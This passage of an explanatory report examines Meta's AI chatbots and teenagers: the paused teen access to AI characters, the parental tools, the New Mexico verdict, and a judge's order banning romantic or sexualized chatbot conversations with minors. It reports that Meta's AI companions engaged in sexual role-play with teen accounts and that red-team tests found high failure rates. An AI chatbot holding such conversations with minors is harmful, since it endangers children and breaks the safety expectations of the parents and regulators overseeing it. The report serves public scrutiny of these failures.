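On 17 October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced parental controls for AI characters in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with all characters, block particular ones, and see which topics their teenagers had discussed. Mosseri and Wang expected the controls to start arriving on Instagram early in 2026. If the March 2024 messages are accurate, staff had asked for a way to turn the chatbots off 19 months before the announcement.

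Mosseri and Wang also listed protections already in place. Teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta had designed the characters not to encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and it used age-prediction software to find teenagers who had signed up as adults. The post gives no test results, so readers cannot tell from it whether the characters did better than the product in the June 2025 report.

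The parental controls did not arrive as planned. On 23 January 2026, Meta added a note to the October post saying that it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally" while it built a new version. The pause would begin "in the coming weeks" and apply to anyone who had given a teen birth date or whom Meta's software suspected of being a teenager. The controls would now come with the new characters, so parents apparently never got a way to turn off the old ones.

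Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that the company's reason was to avoid building the parental controls twice, once for the current characters and again for their replacements, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. This explains why Meta postponed the controls, but it is less convincing as a reason to remove the characters, which teenagers had been using without those controls all along.

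Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that Meta disclosed the pause quietly, on a Friday, days before the New Mexico trial. Another trial over harm to children was due to start in Los Angeles the following week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). The staff messages, which Meta had handed over in discovery, became public the Monday after the announcement. Meta would have known that the state could use them. Concern about the trials is therefore a plausible motive for the pause, although nobody at Meta has confirmed it.

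### After the pause

No announcement ending the pause had turned up by early December 2026. Meta's later changes for teenagers mostly concern the Meta AI assistant, which remained available to them throughout.

In April 2026, Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers had raised with the assistant over the previous seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) lists topics such as school, travel, and health and wellbeing. Parents can open these to see narrower categories, such as mental health, but cannot read the conversations. A topic appears even if the assistant refused to answer, so parents cannot tell from the list whether it responded appropriately. The tool works only for families that have turned on supervision. Meta said the number of supervised US teenagers had more than doubled in a year but did not give the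 number.

Meta added alerts about suicide and self-harm in July. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that an AI system flags worrying conversations and a person reviews each one before Meta contacts a supervising parent. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta sends the alert. More than 75 clinicians specializing in teenage mental health reviewed the assistant's responses to hundreds of prompts, and Meta said it was using their comments to improve the responses.

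The clinicians' review covered the same subject as the third category in the June 2025 report. Meta describes no similar review for sexual exploitation, and says only that it trains the assistant not to hold sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers. Parents can choose a stricter setting that makes the assistant decline more kinds of requests. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta extended this setting and the list of topics to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026.

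On 10 August 2026, Meta stopped everyone, including adults, from creating or editing characters in AI Studio because it wanted to concentrate on products that use its Muse Spark model. This prevented people from building new companions, the activity Sinha had objected to, but existing characters stayed active. Meta did not mention teenagers or safety in the announcement.

Later that month, Meta settled with more than fifty attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion, nearly a third of which depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps. The agreement sets a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram and blocks most use between midnight and 6 a.m. None of the protections Meta lists is specific to chatbots. Direct messages are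 exempt from the time limits so teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, but Meta does not say whether a chat with an AI counts as a direct message. The New Mexico court dealt with chatbots in a separate order.

### Did the testing work as intended?

If Stone's account is accurate, the red team found a serious problem and Meta kept the product from the public, which is the purpose of testing before release. The main evidence against his account is McCoy's word "deployed." The April 2025 block on AI Studio shows that Meta had started to restrict teenagers' access before it had these results.

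The criticism of Meta is stronger for the chatbots that were already public. Meta announced the pause 231 days after the date on the June 2025 report, and teenagers kept access to at least some AI characters during that time. For about the first two months, Meta's written standards still allowed romantic conversations with children. In late August, Common Sense Media reported sexual role-play between Meta's AI companions and teen accounts. Meta had narrowed the choice of characters by October, so the risk to teenagers probably fell over the period.

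The more Meta's public chatbots had in common with the tested product, the more the June results should have worried the company about them. If they ran on the same language model behind the same filters, the results were a direct warning, and canceling one product left the problem in the others. If the tested product was an early model without filters, the results were much less informative about the chatbots teenagers were using. Meta could have checked by running the same test cases on its public characters. It may have done so, but no results are public.

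Meta may also have fixed problems without announcing it. Common Sense Media noticed in August that the Meta AI assistant's filtering had improved. Meta could have made that improvement using the June results, or in response to the Journal's story in April. No public document shows that the June 2025 report caused this or any of the later changes, and Meta has not mentioned the test in any of its announcements.

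Most of the restrictions on public characters came close to bad publicity or a court date.

| Change | Date | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| AI Studio closed to under-18 accounts on Instagram | Late April 2025 | The Journal's investigation, three days earlier |
| Promise to avoid romantic conversations with minors | August 2025 | Reuters' story on the content standards, the same month |
| Parental controls announced | 17 October 2025 | Meta's court filing resisting the release of chatbot records, a week earlier |
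| Teen access to AI characters paused | 23 January 2026 | Start of the New Mexico jury trial, ten days later |

Outside pressure seems to have influenced the public chatbots more than internal testing did. The first two rows are the strongest evidence, because in both cases Meta acted on behavior that journalists had just described. The timing of the October filing may be a coincidence, since parental controls take months to build. Meta was also under criticism for most of this period, so almost any change would have come soon after some unwelcome event.

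Both accounts of Meta's conduct can be true, since Meta could have canceled one chatbot because of a bad test and still been slow to fix the others. The evidence that teenagers kept access is stronger, because it comes from Meta's own announcements and outside tests, while the claim that the test results stopped a launch rests on Stone's post.

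## What part did chatbots play in the verdict and the court's order?

Chatbots played no identifiable part in the jury's March 2026 verdict and a small part in the August judgment. Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop two kinds of chatbot conversation in New Mexico, but he did not cite the June 2025 report. His order was probably on hold by late October.

The jury decided only the Unfair Practices Act claim, and the judge heard the public nuisance claim himself from 4 to 22 May. He kept most of the nuisance evidence from the jury so that jurors would not confuse the two claims, according to the August judgment of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. He considered relevant evidence from both phases in deciding the nuisance claim, so he could use the chatbot results that jurors had seen in February.

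### What the jury decided

On 24 March, after one day of deliberations, the jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case* (2026) reports that the jury also found Meta had acted unconscionably toward minors.

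The judge told jurors to determine the number of violations by counting the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. Jurors settled on 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

A violation in the verdict therefore corresponds to a young person, not to a bad chatbot reply. Zachary Ward, a decision science expert, testified in February that Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. The jury's count is about 42% of that average. It would be a smaller share of all the teenagers who used Instagram there in those years, since new ones joined as others turned 18.

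The verdict doesn't show whether jurors accepted the three failure rates. The instruction on counting violations did not mention chatbots, and jurors did not have to explain which evidence persuaded them. They could have accepted the 66.8% figure, dismissed it as a test of an abandoned product, or forgotten it in the five weeks after Damon McCoy's testimony, and still have reached a count of 75,000 violations.

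If Andy Stone was right that Meta never launched the tested product, then no teenager in New Mexico used it, and its failures could not have directly added anyone to the count.

### Chatbots in the August judgment

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue for limits on what Judge Biedscheid could order. In his ruling on the nuisance claim, he agreed with the comparison and applied it against the company. He wrote that Meta's platforms were the factory, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were the pollution.

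He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund in addition to the jury's penalty, bringing the total to $942 million. Of the fund, $420 million is for treatment and the rest is for screening, referrals, public awareness and administration. None of it is set aside for harm from chatbots.

Only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs mention chatbots. The first, paragraph 33, is two sentences long. In it, Judge Biedscheid found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to users interacting with its chatbots "in a sexualized way." He based this on Brian Levine's testimony of 7 May about such misuse and its dangers to users under 18, citing nine pages of a transcript that runs past page 21,000.

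The paragraph gives no failure rate or count of incidents and does not identify a chatbot. It supports the conclusion that people can misuse Meta's chatbots in this way, but not an estimate of how often they do. Levine may have given more detail in those nine pages.

The finding in paragraph 33 was also marginal to the nuisance ruling, and the judge would almost certainly have found a nuisance without it. On grooming and sextortion (threatening to expose someone's intimate images), he wrote that the most significant harm came from algorithms that recommend adults and adolescents to each other. He relied on other evidence for the effects on mental health, schools and police.

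The judge cited McCoy's 13 February testimony on addictive design, but not McCoy's 16 February testimony on the chatbot tests. This may be because he could order remedies only for harm that was continuing or highly probable, and results from a product that Meta said it had dropped would be weak evidence of either. Or the state's lawyers may not have relied on the June 2025 report in the second phase. Judges leave most of the evidence from a long trial out of their rulings, so the omission does not suggest that he doubted the figures.

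### Foreseeable misuse and Meta's objection to the test

The other three paragraphs, 157 to 159, form a short section on chatbots. Judge Biedscheid first wrote that Meta had spent considerable time in both phases showing that adolescents often get around its age checks and other safety tools. On chatbots, however, he wrote that the company had professed surprise that adolescents and other users were not following its instructions. He cited no witness or exhibit for this surprise, so it is unclear who at Meta expressed it or about which chatbot.

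He concluded that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected." He included malicious and mischievous use in this, along with harm to both the user and other people.

The judge did not address Meta's objection that red-team results do not reflect how users experience the product, but his reasoning weakens the objection. If a company should expect malicious users, it can't dismiss a test result just because the tester acted like one.

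The objection still holds as a point about frequency, since foreseeable misuse can be rare.

The judge cited neither the June 2025 report nor Ravi Sinha's January 2024 warning about underage romantic companions, though both would have supported the judge's point. Red teaming is evidence of foresight, since a company that tests a chatbot against hostile messages evidently expects to receive some. The report would therefore have been relevant whatever its percentages and whether or not Meta launched the product. Sinha's warning would have been even better evidence, because he had predicted one of the specific misuses that the judge went on to prohibit.

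Meta could reply that expecting misuse does not oblige a company to make it impossible. Judge Biedscheid accepted something like this argument when he rejected the state's strictest age-check proposals for younger users because they would have kept out people with a right to use the platforms, but he made no similar allowance for chatbots.

### The two prohibitions

Paragraph 159 requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" two kinds of conversation, depending on the user's age.

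| New Mexico users | What Meta must prohibit and prevent |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | Romantic or sexualized interactions with Meta's AI chatbots |
| Adults | Interactions with an AI chatbot that simulate or discuss a sexualized or romantic interaction with anyone under 18 |

The rule for minors covers romance as well as sex, so it would forbid the "romantic or sensual" conversations that Meta's content standards allowed until August 2025. It applies equally to the Meta AI assistant and AI characters. Meta already says it trains the assistant not to hold such conversations with teenagers, so for that product the order mostly makes a company policy legally binding.

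In the rule for adults, "simulates" covers role-play with a childlike persona, but "discusses" could also cover a parent asking for advice about a teacher who has groomed their child. The judge probably did not intend to forbid that. Meta's guidelines from autumn 2025 let chatbots discuss abuse as a subject, but a strict reading of the order would require the company to stop some of those discussions with adults in New Mexico.

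Read literally, the order's word "prevent" requires a failure rate of zero, even with users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards, though a court would probably consider Meta's efforts before penalizing it for a single bad reply. Elsewhere in the judgment, Judge Biedscheid required Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over five years. He set no such target for chatbots and did not require Meta to test them.

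The chatbot rule is also strict about age. It applies to "users under the age of 18," while the judge's limits on notifications apply only to accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to minors. The chatbot rule therefore seems to protect a teenager who has signed up as an adult, though Meta would have to identify that teenager first. The judge ordered Meta to treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until they prove otherwise, but he called his package of age measures "far from ideal or sufficient."

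The chatbot rules apply only in New Mexico and do not cover suicide, self-harm, violence or hate. They therefore leave out two of the three categories in the June 2025 report.

Another gap is WhatsApp, which Judge Biedscheid excluded from his orders because it does not recommend harmful content or predators to adolescents. That reason does not fit chatbots well, since a teenager can start a conversation with Meta AI in WhatsApp without any recommendation. It is less clear whether the rules cover the separate Meta AI app. The judge wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram, but paragraph 159 refers to Meta's chatbots in general.

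### Five years of reports

Meta's obligations last five years from 6 August 2026. This period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a supersedeas bond, a guarantee that it will pay the judgment if it loses. By 30 June and 31 December each year, Meta must report to the court and the state on its compliance with each measure. It must also file the reports in the case, which should normally make them public.

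The judge did not specify what a report on chatbots should contain. Meta could describe its policies and filters without giving a failure rate, although the state or the judge could call a hearing to ask for more.

Judge Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor, mainly because he found the proposed standards vague, but said he might appoint someone later if a particular requirement caused frequent disputes. Until then, the state would have to find violations itself and bring them to him. Its investigators used decoy accounts before the lawsuit and could do so again, posing as teenagers and talking to the chatbots. Under a rule that requires prevention, the state would not have to show how often ordinary users see violations, which such a test could not measure.

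### Meta's response and the appeal

After both the verdict and the August judgment, Meta said it would appeal. It had no deadline for introducing the new safeguards, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Attorney General Raúl Torrez told Source NM that the appeal could take "months, if not years," and that he would ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime.

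The chatbot rules could be vulnerable on appeal because the judge explained them only briefly. He declined to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms, partly because doing so could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The chatbot rules directly restrict what conversations can contain, yet he did not discuss either law in the section on chatbots. Section 230 is probably the weaker defense for Meta because Meta's own model writes the replies, though characters designed by users could complicate that argument.

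Meta could also dispute that the harm was continuing. It had announced a pause on teenagers' access to AI characters more than six months before the judgment, and the judge did not mention the pause. The state could answer that teenagers still had access to the assistant, that adults still had access to the characters, and that Meta could end the pause at any time.

Mike Masnick, writing for the technology policy blog Techdirt, objected to the order more generally, complaining that a judge was making design decisions about Meta's products. He acknowledged that Meta itself had suggested many of the changes. Judge Biedscheid credited Meta with suggesting the age measures he adopted, but not the chatbot rules.

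On 8 September, Meta asked the court to vacate, or cancel, both the $375 million judgment and the August one. Rijo (2026) writes in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, an account of Meta's quarterly report to investors, that the court then "stayed the judgment," meaning it suspended enforcement. Rijo does not say which judgment the court stayed or for how long.

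No ruling on Meta's motions and no notice of appeal had been found by early December 2026. Companies often wait for the trial judge to rule on such motions before they appeal. The chatbot rules are therefore probably not enforceable for now, though the stay may cover only the money or may have ended since October. If the stay covers the whole August judgment, Meta may not have to file its first compliance report on 31 December. The five-year term could still be running, since the judge provided for a pause only during appeals.

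Meta's August national settlement does not replace the order, because it does not cover New Mexico's cases, as Rijo notes. The state's separate data privacy case against Meta is easy to confuse with this one because Torrez brought both under the Unfair Practices Act. Another judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in the privacy case in October, according to Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026). That penalty concerned Meta's public statements about its privacy practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The penalty has no known connection to the chatbot tests.
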